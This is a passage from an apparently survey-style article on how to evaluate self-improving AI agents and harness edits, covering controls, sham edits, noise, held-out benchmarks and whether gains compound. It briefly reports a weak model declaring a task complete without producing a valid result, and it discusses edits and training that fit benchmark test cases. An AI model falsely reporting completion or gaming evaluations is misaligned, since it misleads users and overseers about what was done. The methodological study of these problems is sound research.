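| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 73.2 | 54.0 | 24.4 |
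| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 25.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling strength gain the most. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench, where Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B gain far more than the rest. It is much weaker on MCP-Atlas and barely visible on SkillsBench, where four models start below 6% and gain anywhere from 1 to 15 points. They acknowledge that SkillsBench is noisier for models that start so low.

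Taking the best of three gains can also overstate improvement through chance. Haiku gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench with Sonnet as editor, but its score fell slightly with the other two editors, so its average gain was 0.3 points. The same solver still ranks first on each benchmark when the gains are averaged, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on this choice.

The strongest models have less left to gain, but the weakest, which have the most room to improve, still gained little on the two large benchmarks. Lin and colleagues examined the SkillsBench logs to find out why, and found two ways a weak model can fail to benefit from a good harness.

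Sometimes the model never loads the skill. In one task, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. SkillsBench accepts only one action at a time and rejected the message, so the model never saw the instructions.

The other is that the model loads the skill and then doesn't follow it. A skill for turning an essay into an audiobook gave one method for producing speech and several to fall back on. Qwen3-32B tried the first step, got an error about a missing file, and never tried the alternatives. By the tenth turn, it had declared the task complete without producing a valid result.

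To measure how often models follow a skill, Lin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs, with the models' names hidden, and judge whether the solver carried out the instructions.

| Solver | Attempts in which it loaded a skill | Of those, attempts in which it followed the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% |
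| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% |

Weak models also follow instructions less closely as an attempt goes on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

These measurements fit the weakest model well but don't explain the whole pattern. Qwen3-235B followed only 35% of the skills it loaded on SkillsBench, yet it gained more than any other model on SWE-bench. Either it follows instructions about code much better, or a skill can help without the solver following it closely.

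The harness is also partly responsible for the first failure. A more forgiving loader would have accepted Qwen3-32B's message, but the editors in this experiment could not change tools, so they could not add one. The harness that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the small Gemma model used code to block repeated messages, and Gemma's score rose by 23 points. A block like this works even when a weak model ignores written advice. Lin and colleagues recommend training models to load and follow instructions more reliably, but it may be quicker to change the harness so that it depends less on the model following them.

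Gains don't always shrink as models get stronger. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) ran Lee and colleagues' search method on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two solvers. Compared with the better of two hand-built harnesses, the search raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 52.8% to 62.9% (nine more tasks) and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B's from 34.8% to 42.7% (seven more). The search and the final score used the same tasks, with one attempt each, so both gains probably contain some luck. At 52.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna still had plenty of room to improve, which may matter more than its strength.

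### A better harness or a better model

A developer who wants a higher score can improve the harness or pay for a larger model, and when the agent gets one attempt per task, the harness is sometimes better value. Kim and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of gain are alike. A better harness might make an agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, which they call elicitation, or let it solve tasks it could not solve before, which they call expansion.

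An ordinary score can't separate these, so they used pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimated chance that a random k of those attempts include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in four attempts, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Averaging over the tasks gives the agent's pass@k. At k = 1 this is the ordinary success rate. At k = n it is the share of tasks with any success at all, which Kim and colleagues call coverage.

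They compared a small model with an optimized harness against a larger model with the original one. Claude Opus 5 wrote the optimized harnesses. On the 100 test cases of LawBench, the results were:

| Solver and harness | One attempt | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimized | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 28.0% | 60% |
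| GPT-OSS-120B, optimized | 38.7% | 59% |

On one attempt, the small model with the better harness beats the model six times its size by 16 points. That lead disappears at 11 attempts, and by 64 the larger model is ahead by four cases. The harness added 25 points on one attempt but only 3 points of coverage, so it mostly elicited what the model could already do and brought few new cases within reach, even with an editor as strong as Opus 5. Switching to the larger model added 9 points on one attempt and 7 of coverage.

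Four cases out of 100 are not many. Preparing the harness's memory of worked examples once, instead of rebuilding it for every attempt, also lowered its coverage to 53%, the same as the original harness. But in each of three separate searches, the larger model also did better at 64 attempts, on average across three datasets.

One of those datasets, Symptom2Disease, contributes almost nothing to that finding, however. The task is to pick one of 22 diagnoses, and an agent guessing at random would be right at least once in 64 attempts about 95% of the time. The three systems compared on it all scored between 94.8% and 95.8%. Kim and colleagues checked for guessing only at 4 and 8 attempts, where the agents do far better than chance.

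Coverage is also useful only if a person or a program can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A lawyer who asks once cares about the first column. In coding, tests can identify a good attempt, and a harness can include that selection step. The DGM's late agents chose among several candidate solutions, which turned some of the model's coverage into a higher score on a single submission, partly because they made more attempts.

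Kim and colleagues guarded against this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, by giving the optimized harnesses the same limits on model calls and searches as the original. They compared Qwen3-8B with the larger Qwen3-32B. Over all 300 questions, the smaller model scored higher after one attempt with two of the optimized harnesses, and it still scored higher after 128 attempts with one of them.

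On the hard questions, however, the small model's coverage was 70.7% with its original harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the optimized ones, while the larger model reached 78.1%. These percentages match a set of 41 hard questions, so the optimized harnesses covered 29 or 30 of them and the larger model 32. That gap alone could be luck, but it was persistent. In one search, none of the 40 candidate harnesses matched the larger model on the hard questions at any number of attempts.

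Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. The new search raised the small model's success rate on a single attempt at a hard question from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%. The small model's coverage, the share of hard questions it could solve at all, stayed at 73.2%.

Scoring rules can distort this kind of comparison. Under HotpotQA's usual exact-match rule, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B on one attempt, because full sentences such as "Marcy Playground was formed first" counted as wrong when the expected answer was just the band's name. When Kim and colleagues switched to a more lenient scorer, the larger model scored higher. Anyone who swaps models under a fixed harness can have the same problem, and may mistake a difference in phrasing for worse performance.

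A harness can produce real expansion when the agent has to find information. In one HotpotQA question, the agent had to identify the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, never found the article on George Litto in 128 attempts, and reported that the text didn't mention the producer. The optimized harness instead searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122, without the model needing any new ability.

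The effect was similar on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort and compared improving the harness with raising the effort to high. In 128 attempts, the original harness covered 82.5% of the hard tasks and the optimized ones covered 88.9% and 92.1%, a gain of four to six tasks out of about 63. Raising the reasoning effort also reached 92.1%, the same as the best harness.

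On HotpotQA, optimizing the harness increased coverage more than switching to a larger model did. GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness solved 89.0% of the questions at least once in 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness solved 85.3%.

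## How to design runs that separate the sources

Few teams run thorough controls for each source of help. Chen and colleagues read 90 papers in which builders call their own system recursively self-improving. In 33, the builders compared the system with an alternative that had the same budget. In 17, they included a control such as scrambled feedback or random acceptance of edits. That count is probably too low, because human readers who rechecked a random sample found such controls more often. Only 20 papers reported two or more complete reruns with results checked outside the search.

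### A control for each source

The table gives one control run for each source of help.

| Source of help | Control run | Keep equal | Wrong conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger editor | The solver's own model writes the edits | Editor's harness, what it can read, what it may change, budget | "The agent improved itself," when a more capable model improved it |
| Improving editor | The seed agent makes every edit | Diagnoser, archive, selection rule, number of attempts | "The gains compound" |
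| Diagnosis of failures | Feedback from the wrong task, and a run with no feedback | Length, position and format of the feedback; the solver's model | "The agent learned from its mistakes" |
| Human guidance | One sentence of instructions, no named goals, a bare starting agent | Tasks, rounds, selection rule, a working answer format | "The agent discovered this unaided" |
| Changed model | Old and new harness on one fixed version of the model | Reasoning effort, sampling settings, dates of the runs | "The new harness caused the rise" |
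| Selection | Random or sham edits under the same selection rule | Number of candidates, tasks, attempts per task | "The score rose, so the edits were good" |
| Extra attempts | The starting agent retries each task | Attempts or tokens, access to tests, how the final answer is chosen | "The harness is better," when it only tries more often |

An equal budget can mean equal attempts, money, tokens or time, and the choice affects the result. If both editors get 80 attempts, the run compares the quality of their edits. If both get $500, a cheaper editor makes many more attempts and may win with worse edits. Chen and colleagues recommend stating which quantity was matched, because the same number of proposals can take different amounts of tokens and time.

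A claim that a late editor is better than an early one needs a further run, in which both start from the same solver.

The control for human guidance needs an answer format that works from the start. Otherwise the run mostly measures how long each editor takes to find a formatting error, as probably happened with paper review in *Hyperagents*.

Mismatched feedback has to look like real feedback. Bhutani and colleagues shuffled true descriptions of earlier edits so that each appeared beside another edit's result, and kept the heading, the position in the prompt and the number of entries the same. This is better than filler text because the editor still reads true descriptions of real edits, and only the match between edit and result is wrong. But their system also switched the solver's model partway through, which is why the table lists the model among the things to keep equal.

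The gap between runs with true and mismatched feedback shows whether the feedback's content matters. The gap between runs with mismatched feedback and no feedback shows how much the editor gains just from seeing examples of the agent at work. Since deliberately wrong answers did little harm in the experiments on prompts, a study whose only control is a run with no feedback could attribute gains to the diagnosis that came from seeing the examples.

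### Sham edits

A sham edit is a placebo that goes through the same testing and selection as a real edit, so any rise in the score comes from the procedure itself.

Chen and colleagues work out what to expect when no edit changes anything. Suppose a system scores the starting agent and then N worthless candidates, and keeps a candidate whenever it beats the best score so far. If the noise in each score is independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being a record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted edits is therefore

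1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

which is 4.2 for 99 candidates. The winning score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the starting score. With the 2.3 points of noise that Rong He assumed for each DGM evaluation, 99 worthless edits would appear to add almost 6 points. A fresh test of the winner would show no gain. Real loops test their candidates on the same tasks, so the noise isn't fully independent and the true figure will differ.

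Edits that nobody would expect to matter can add noise to scores. Rong He made ten copies of each starting set of instructions that differed only in whitespace. On 240 held-out questions, Qwen3-4B's score changed by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, and Phi-4-mini's by between −1.7 and +4.2. A 3-point gain with Phi-4-mini is therefore within the range that whitespace changes alone can produce.

Whitespace edits control only for luck in scoring. Random edits that change the agent's behaviour are a harder control to beat, because selection can build on the lucky ones, as it did in Rong He's simulation of the DGM. Since arbitrary changes to code rarely work, a practical version might have the editor propose changes without seeing any benchmark results, then test and select them as usual. If the full system does no better than this control, the benchmark feedback isn't contributing much.

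*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) used a random-edit control on a system that predicts laboratory assay results. A language model edits the prediction program and chooses which samples to measure next. Over 108 runs of each version, the system ranked samples no better with the language model in full control than with random edits. The difference was −0.008 on a correlation-based scale (95% confidence interval −0.034 to +0.018). A separate search over settings, with more data, gained 0.072, so the starting program could still be improved. Without a check like this, a null result can mean that no edit could have helped.

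An experimenter can study the selection rule by applying different rules to the same edits. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) did this with agents that call functions, comparing two rules with the same test budget. The first kept any edit that raised the score, and the second kept an edit only if a statistical test on matched attempts supported it. In nine of the repeated runs, the agent ended up worse under the first rule but not the second, and the reverse never happened.

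### Plain retries at equal budget

An edited harness may do better only because it tries more often, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared harness editing with plain retries on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method got five attempts per task, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness, using AHE, a published search method. The table gives averages over the three models.

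| Method | Final answer correct, no test results available | Solved at least once, test results available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Editing one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Editing a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, editing one shared harness did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original. With test results, it solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, but five attempts with the unedited harness solved 82.0%. The budget counted only attempts at tasks, not the editor's own reading and writing, so a full count would make harness editing look worse.

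The comparison is also a little unfair to editing because retries take the same compute on every new task, while a better harness would keep helping after the editing is done. So the researchers split the benchmark into 45 tasks for editing, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after editing. With three models, two runs and 34 tasks, noise could be as large as 5 points, so the test might have missed a modest gain but probably not a large one.

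Editing the harness sometimes works better than retrying. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to work out, the researchers let the agent edit its harness separately for each game and gave both methods the same number of actions. Editing raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent wrote tools that, for example, compared successive frames of the game. The researchers suggest that editing is most useful when tasks are long and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback.

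### Removing one source or adding one

An experimenter can measure a source by removing it from the full system and seeing how far the score falls, or by adding it to a bare system and seeing how far the score rises. The two results match only if the source contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

When two sources need each other, removing one makes it look more valuable than adding it does, and when they do the same job, removing one makes it look less valuable. Suppose that both the diagnoser and a human-written goal push the editor towards fixing empty patches. Removing either one barely hurts performance, because the other still pushes the editor the same way. Someone who ran only single removals might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both ruins the system.

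In the study of laboratory assays, the effect of letting the language model edit the prediction program depended on how the system picked samples. When it picked them at random, editing raised the ranking score from 0.603 to 0.647. When a fixed rule picked samples that looked promising or uncertain, editing lowered the score from 0.589 to 0.576.

A full factorial design separates the sources by running every combination of them. If four sources can each be on or off (an editor that can change, a separate diagnoser, detailed human instructions, and selection by score), there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and five runs of each make 80 runs. Testing the full system and four versions that each lack one source takes 25 runs, also at five each.

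The benefit of the extra 55 runs depends on how much repeated runs of the same system vary. The middle 90% of Rong He's simulated DGM runs on SWE-bench spanned 28 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between runs. The table below uses that standard deviation and a cost of $22,000 per run.

| Design | Combinations | Runs | Cost | Standard error of one source's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
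| Full system, four removals | 5 | 25 | $550,000 | 5.4 points |
| The same, plus the bare system and four additions | 10 | 50 | $1.1 million | 5.4 points |
| Every combination | 16 | 80 | $1.76 million | 1.9 points, averaged over the other settings |

In the factorial, half of the 80 runs have a given source and half don't, so each effect is estimated by comparing 40 runs with 40 instead of five with five. Getting the same precision from removals alone would take 40 runs of each version, or 200 in total. But the factorial's estimate is an average over every combination of the other sources, including combinations nobody would use. Estimating the effect of removing one source from the full system still means comparing five runs with five, unless the data show that the sources hardly interact.

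The 10-combination design is a sensible compromise. If adding each source and removing it have roughly the same size of effect, interactions are probably small. If the two effects differ for two of the sources, the experimenter can run the missing combinations of those two. Running a well-chosen half of the 16 combinations also reduces the number of runs, but then some pairs of interactions cannot be told apart.

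A full factorial is worth its cost when runs are cheap or when a team wants to estimate each source's share of the gain. The Shapley average used earlier for the DGM's harness and model requires a score for every combination. PRISM, the prompt and middleware search by Zhao and colleagues, costs about $64 per search on Retail with Claude Opus as editor, so 80 runs would cost around $5,000. For the DGM on SWE-bench, even 25 runs cost more than most groups can afford. A team that only wants to know whether it can drop the diagnoser needs to run only the full system and the system without the diagnoser.

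### How much noise to expect

If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 50% score is 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. For the difference between two such agents tested on separate sets of these sizes, it is 9.1 and 5.0 points.

Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces noise, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. Of 58 tasks, a typical DGM edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. The standard error of the difference is then about √13 / 58, or 6.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 if each agent were tested on a different set of tasks. Even so, one comparison of this size can detect only large gains. If 13 tasks change, an edit must fix at least 11 and break at most 2 to reach the usual 5% significance level, which is a gain of at least 15.5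 points.

Results for each task also show where a lead comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on a single task in that group.

These standard errors describe how the agent would do on other tasks like these. Running the same agent again on the same tasks gives a smaller spread. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two harnesses ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's output is). The gap between the highest and lowest of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral 2 with the simpler harness averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half of what the formula gives. Scaled down to 60 tasks, that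 would be about 3 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero. Small differences early in an attempt lead to quite different solutions.

Repeating an evaluation reduces only the noise in that evaluation. The search also varies, because a second run of the whole loop would find different edits, so ten tests of one final agent can't show how good the search method is. Chen and colleagues found that 66 of the 90 papers reported only one run of the loop or did not say how many they ran.

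A power calculation before the experiment shows how many runs it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% level, a rule of thumb is

runs per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 8.5 points, detecting the 11-point gap between the full DGM and its fixed-editor version would take about 10 runs of each, or $440,000. If the true gap were 7 points, as in Rong He's simulation, detecting it would take about 24 runs of each and cost over $1 million. Five runs of each could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. On Polyglot, where the DGM's three runs had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, five runs of each could detect a gap of about 4 points. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, though, so planning for more runs would be safer.

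### Separate tasks for editing, choosing and reporting

Zhao and colleagues divide a benchmark into three sets of tasks. The editor sees failures from the repair set, scores on the gate set determine which harness to keep, and the scorecard set is used once, at the end, to measure the gain. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, each run has 100 tasks for repair, 100 for the gate and 600 for the scorecard, so the final score has a standard error of at most about 2 points. The customer-service benchmarks have only 114 tasks each, split into 20 for repair, 20 for the gate and 74 for the scorecard. With one attempt per task and a score of 50%, the standard error there is almost 6 points.

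The gate set is needed because an editor that reads a task's logs can write an edit that suits that task. The scorecard is needed because choosing the best of many candidates on the gate set favours lucky ones. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does household tasks and tests changes to itself overnight. One night, its own small tests showed it completing more tasks, but a check on 256 reserved tasks did not confirm the improvement. The agent wrote many edits over the study and kept one.

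Chen and colleagues counted 54 of their 90 papers (60%) as reporting results on tasks that weren't used for selection. The share was 45% in the random sample that human readers rechecked, so the first count is probably too high.

For repeated searches, Zhao and colleagues drew four non-overlapping sets of repair tasks. This tests whether the search works regardless of which failures it is given. But the sets used for scoring do overlap. Each contains 74 tasks drawn from the same 114, so any two share at least 34, and the four results aren't fully independent.

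Their reliable-lift measure, RelLift₉₅, is the unlucky-case gain that appeared earlier in the comparison of editors. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Divide the budget by the average cost of a search, and round down. With $400 and searches that cost $100, the developer can afford four.
2. Draw that many searches at random, with replacement, from the ones actually run.
3. Keep the search whose harness did best on the gate set, and record its gain on the scorecard.
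4. Repeat 5,000 times and take the 5th percentile of the recorded gains.

The scorecard isn't used to choose the harness, so reliable lift includes the risk of choosing a bad one. On BFCL, reliable lift was 12.0 points for PRISM and 9.1 for hill climbing with unrestricted middleware. On Retail it was 10.1 for PRISM and −1.2 for hill climbing, and on Telecom 7.8 and −8.1, even though hill climbing's best run beat PRISM's on both.

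Each figure rests on at most 16 real searches, and the 5,000 repetitions don't add any data, so the 5th percentile depends heavily on one or two of the worst searches. Zhao and colleagues say so, and they don't treat small differences between methods as real.

An experimenter can compute the same measure for each row of the table of controls. A diagnoser, for example, might look useless from the average gain alone but prevent the worst runs.

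### Finding out which edits mattered

Controls on whole runs show what a source of help is worth but not which edits produced the gain. One way to find out is to test parts of the final harness separately. Melcer and colleagues split one of their best prompts into its eight main sections and tested it with one section missing, then with only one section present. Both tests are needed because two sections that repeat the same advice will each seem unnecessary when the other remains.

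Another way is to study many edits from old logs. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) collected about 20,000 before-and-after comparisons of prompts from three optimizers, using five models and 11 benchmarks. For the main analysis of about 2,100 comparisons, GPT-4o scored each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant content, and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy after edits that increased a feature with the change after edits that didn't, weighting the comparison to adjust for differences between the original prompts, such as length and room for improvement.

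The same kind of edit helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding irrelevant content was associated with a 6.0-point loss on tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, but a 3.2-point gain on common-sense questions. Telling the model to monitor its reasoning was associated with a 6.2-point gain on the sequence tasks and a 1.9-point loss on the common-sense questions. An average over all tasks would hide most of the harm from both kinds of edit.

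This evidence is weaker than evidence from a controlled run. Gong and Wen made 60 comparisons, of which 11 were significant before correction and only two after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both concern the sequence tasks, so the contrast with common-sense questions is only suggestive. Optimizers also change several things in one edit and tend to add certain instructions after a prompt has failed, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Logs like these are good for finding a suspect edit, but testing it requires removing it from the harness and rerunning the agent.

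Rong He recommends reporting three results for each edit: whether it repaired the failure that prompted it, whether it repaired related failures, and how much it changed the score on held-out tasks. In the experiments on small models, edits often repaired the failure that prompted them without improving the held-out score. If the system picks the failure at random, as the DGM does, its logs are enough to run the test of directedness described earlier.

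### Gains that vanish on a new benchmark

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark share its format, its tools and often its grader, so a harness can fit the benchmark without fitting any particular task. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *RRSI* by evolving harnesses on one benchmark and running them unchanged on others. Claude Opus 4.8 filled every role (solver, editor, analyst and critic).

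They first evolved harnesses on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The table gives scores on those tasks, scores on 40 held-out Harvey LAB tasks, and the average score across three other benchmarks of office and professional work. TTHE and HarnessX are two more published search methods. All the methods started from the same harness and tested the same number of candidates.

| Method | Tasks used in the search | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Three new benchmarks |
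|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All the methods improved by about 2 points on the held-out legal tasks, but two of them scored below the unedited harness on the new benchmarks. RRSI gained the least on the tasks used for the search and the most on the new benchmarks.

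RRSI stands for "regularized recursive self-improvement." In machine learning, regularization means limits that stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. RRSI applies limits to the search at two points. When the editor proposes changes:

- It can bundle several changes into one candidate early in the run, but fewer and fewer later on, so that it becomes clearer which change helped.
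- It sees a record of every earlier edit and its result, including the failures.
- If progress stalls, it has to spend part of its effort on parts of the harness it hasn't touched.

When the system chooses which changes to keep:

- A critic reads each edit before testing and rejects any that mention task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.
- Before the search, the system runs the unedited harness several times to measure the noise. A candidate that scores below the best so far by more than that noise is out.
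- A candidate that costs more to run has to earn it with a higher score.
- The system flags parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains, so that the editor can delete them.

Xia and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two sets of limits in a small factorial design. With neither set, the score on the new benchmarks was 40.3. Limits on proposals alone raised it to 41.0, limits on selection alone to 41.9, and both together to 43.6. The limits on proposals therefore added 0.7 points on their own and 1.7 points when the limits on selection were already in place. The two sets seem to reinforce each other, but the one-point difference between these gains could easily be noise. The search with no limits scored highest of the four on the tasks it trained on (92.8), which fits the idea that part of a high search score is overfitting.

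Some of RRSI's extra 3.9 points may come from doing more work on each task rather than from better design. Its harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, while the unedited one used 1.56 million, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the search gets part of its gain this way. Running the unedited harness with retries up to the same number of tokens would show how much of the gain comes from the extra work.

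The gap between old and new benchmarks also appeared in coding. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the solver, RRSI gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which it searched on, and 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which it did not. Both gains may be real, but only the smaller one gives much evidence of how the harness would do on a different kind of coding work.

Kim and colleagues found that a gain can also disappear when a harness gets more attempts at each question. They took a harness optimized on three text-classification datasets and tested it on three new ones. With one attempt per question, it did slightly better than the original harness on two of the new datasets. With 64 attempts, it solved fewer questions than the original on all three.

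### What to report

A reader can judge where a gain came from if the paper includes:

- **The claim.** A better agent, a search that works repeatedly, and an editor that has itself improved each need different evidence.
- **Every model.** Give the exact version that solved, edited, diagnosed and judged, both before and after the run.
- **The controls.** For each source in the table, name the control run and what it kept equal, or say that nobody tested that source.
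- **The tasks.** Give the number used for editing, choosing and reporting, and how the team picked the agent whose score appears in the headline.
- **All the searches.** Include failed ones, with the average and the spread of their results.
- **Results for each task.** Readers can then compare agents on the same tasks and see how many each edit fixed and broke.
- **The costs.** Give the price of the search, and the tokens or attempts per task for both the first and the final agent.
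- **A new benchmark.** Put the gain there next to the gain on the benchmark used for the search.
- **The plan.** State which comparisons the team chose before seeing any results. Rong He published the plan for the second study along with dated amendments, one of which corrected an error after the data had come in.

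## What the source of a gain implies for claims of recursive improvement

Two agents can gain the same number of points but differ in how much further they are likely to improve. If a stronger model wrote the edits, the agent will probably stop improving once that model has no more improvements to contribute, until someone supplies a better one. If the agent became better at editing itself, each gain should make the next one larger. Forecasts of rapid, self-sustaining progress in AI assume something like this second case.

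### Eighty rounds with different editors

A toy calculation shows how hard it is to tell such agents apart from their scores. Let s be the agent's score, starting at 20, and let each round change it by this rule:

s_{t+1} = s_t + a + b × (s_t − 20)

Here a is the average gain per round from the editor that people supplied, and b is the extra gain for each point the agent has already improved. The numbers are invented, except for the starting score and the 80 rounds, which match the DGM's SWE-bench run.

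- **Fixed editor:** a = 0.25 and b = 0 throughout.
- **Upgraded editor:** the same until round 30, when somebody swaps in a stronger model and a rises to 0.5.
- **Compounding editor:** a = 0.25 and b = 0.0125, so an agent that scores 40 gains twice as much per round as one that scores 20.

The last column of the table is a compounding editor with a fifth of the feedback (b = 0.0025).

| Round | Fixed | Upgraded at round 30 | Compounding | Weakly compounding |
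|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| 40 | 30.0 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 30.5 |
| 60 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 36.2 |
| 80 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 42.1 |
| 120 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 88.8 | 54.9 |

Only the editors with b above zero compound. But all four curves are within a point of each other for the first 20 rounds, and the upgraded and compounding editors stay within about 1.5 points of each other for the whole run. That gap is smaller than the noise in one DGM evaluation, and real edits also help or hurt at random, so one run could not distinguish these two editors. Their curves diverge only in the next 40 rounds.

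Weak feedback is even harder to see. While b is small, compounding adds roughly ½ab t² points after t rounds, so a run half as long has only a quarter of the effect. With b = 0.0025, the effect is about 2 points after 80 rounds, which is less than the noise in one evaluation. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, which flattens every curve near the top and can hide real compounding.

Starting an early and a late editor from the same solver works better here too. The compounding editor from round 70 would gain about 0.6 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the original. The upgraded editor would also gain more than the original, but because it runs on a stronger model. Both editors therefore have to run on the same model, which would bring the upgraded editor's gain back down to 0.25.

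For the DGM itself, Rong He's slope of −0.15 between a parent's score and the effect of its edit is a rough estimate of b, and compounding would require a positive slope. The upper end of the confidence interval is +0.02 per working edit, or about 0.01 per round, since only about half the rounds produced a working agent. That is not far below the value for the compounding editor in the table, so the logs are weak evidence against compounding and do not rule it out.

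Most of the help described so far belongs in a. An agent's improvement does not make a diagnoser like o1, or an engineer who writes a new strategy, any better at proposing fixes. *Harness^2* (2026) separates the harness that carries out a task from the harness that improves it, and keeps the improving harness fixed during the task. Afterwards the system adds the harnesses it adopted, and the lessons from refining them, to a library that guides later improvements. Any compounding therefore has to happen from one task to the next. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

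### Do harness edits add ability?

Whether gains can grow also depends on what the edits contain. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) write in *SIA* that harness edits concentrate on "software-engineering hygiene": parsing the model's output, retrying after errors and sending tool calls to the right function. They add that such edits rarely supply reasoning that the model could not have produced with some prompt. If they are right, the gains should run out, because an agent has only so many parsing bugs to fix.

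They offer this as a recurring observation about other groups' systems and don't count the edits. Still, much of the evidence fits it, from the DGM's better edit tool to the repaired answer format in *Hyperagents*. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* is well designed for this question because it uses the same editing recipe and the same rules for sorting failures for every pairing of programming language and model, so any difference between the resulting harnesses must come from the language, the model or chance. For Go, all three editors found the same fix, which was to tell the solver not to spoil its own tests. This is a working habit that takes no special knowledge of Go, which may be why a small model found it too.

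The results in *SIA* itself fit less well. Its editor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved a GPT-OSS-120B agent on LawBench, where the agent must choose among 191 criminal charges. The score rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with the model's weights fixed. Most of that gain came after the editor rebuilt the agent around a standard text classifier, which picks a charge from the frequency of short character sequences in the case description. The rebuild went far beyond hygiene because it gave the agent a new ability without adding to the language model's legal knowledge. That ability presumably came from the classifier learning from the benchmark's 5,332 labelled training cases.

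Hebbar and colleagues then let the editor also train the model's weights, and the score reached 70.1%. They take this as evidence that training builds intuitions about a subject that no harness can provide. But the training rewards came from running the model's scripts on the test cases, which weakens that evidence. The harness edits also used scores from those cases, though tuning a simple classifier on 913 of them probably inflates the result much less.

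Even a real new ability doesn't necessarily lead to further gains. For example, a classifier for Chinese criminal charges doesn't help Claude write the next edit. Only edits that help with editing could lead to further gains. The agents in *SelfSearch* built a tool of this kind, for reading old logs, but its effect on the score was small.

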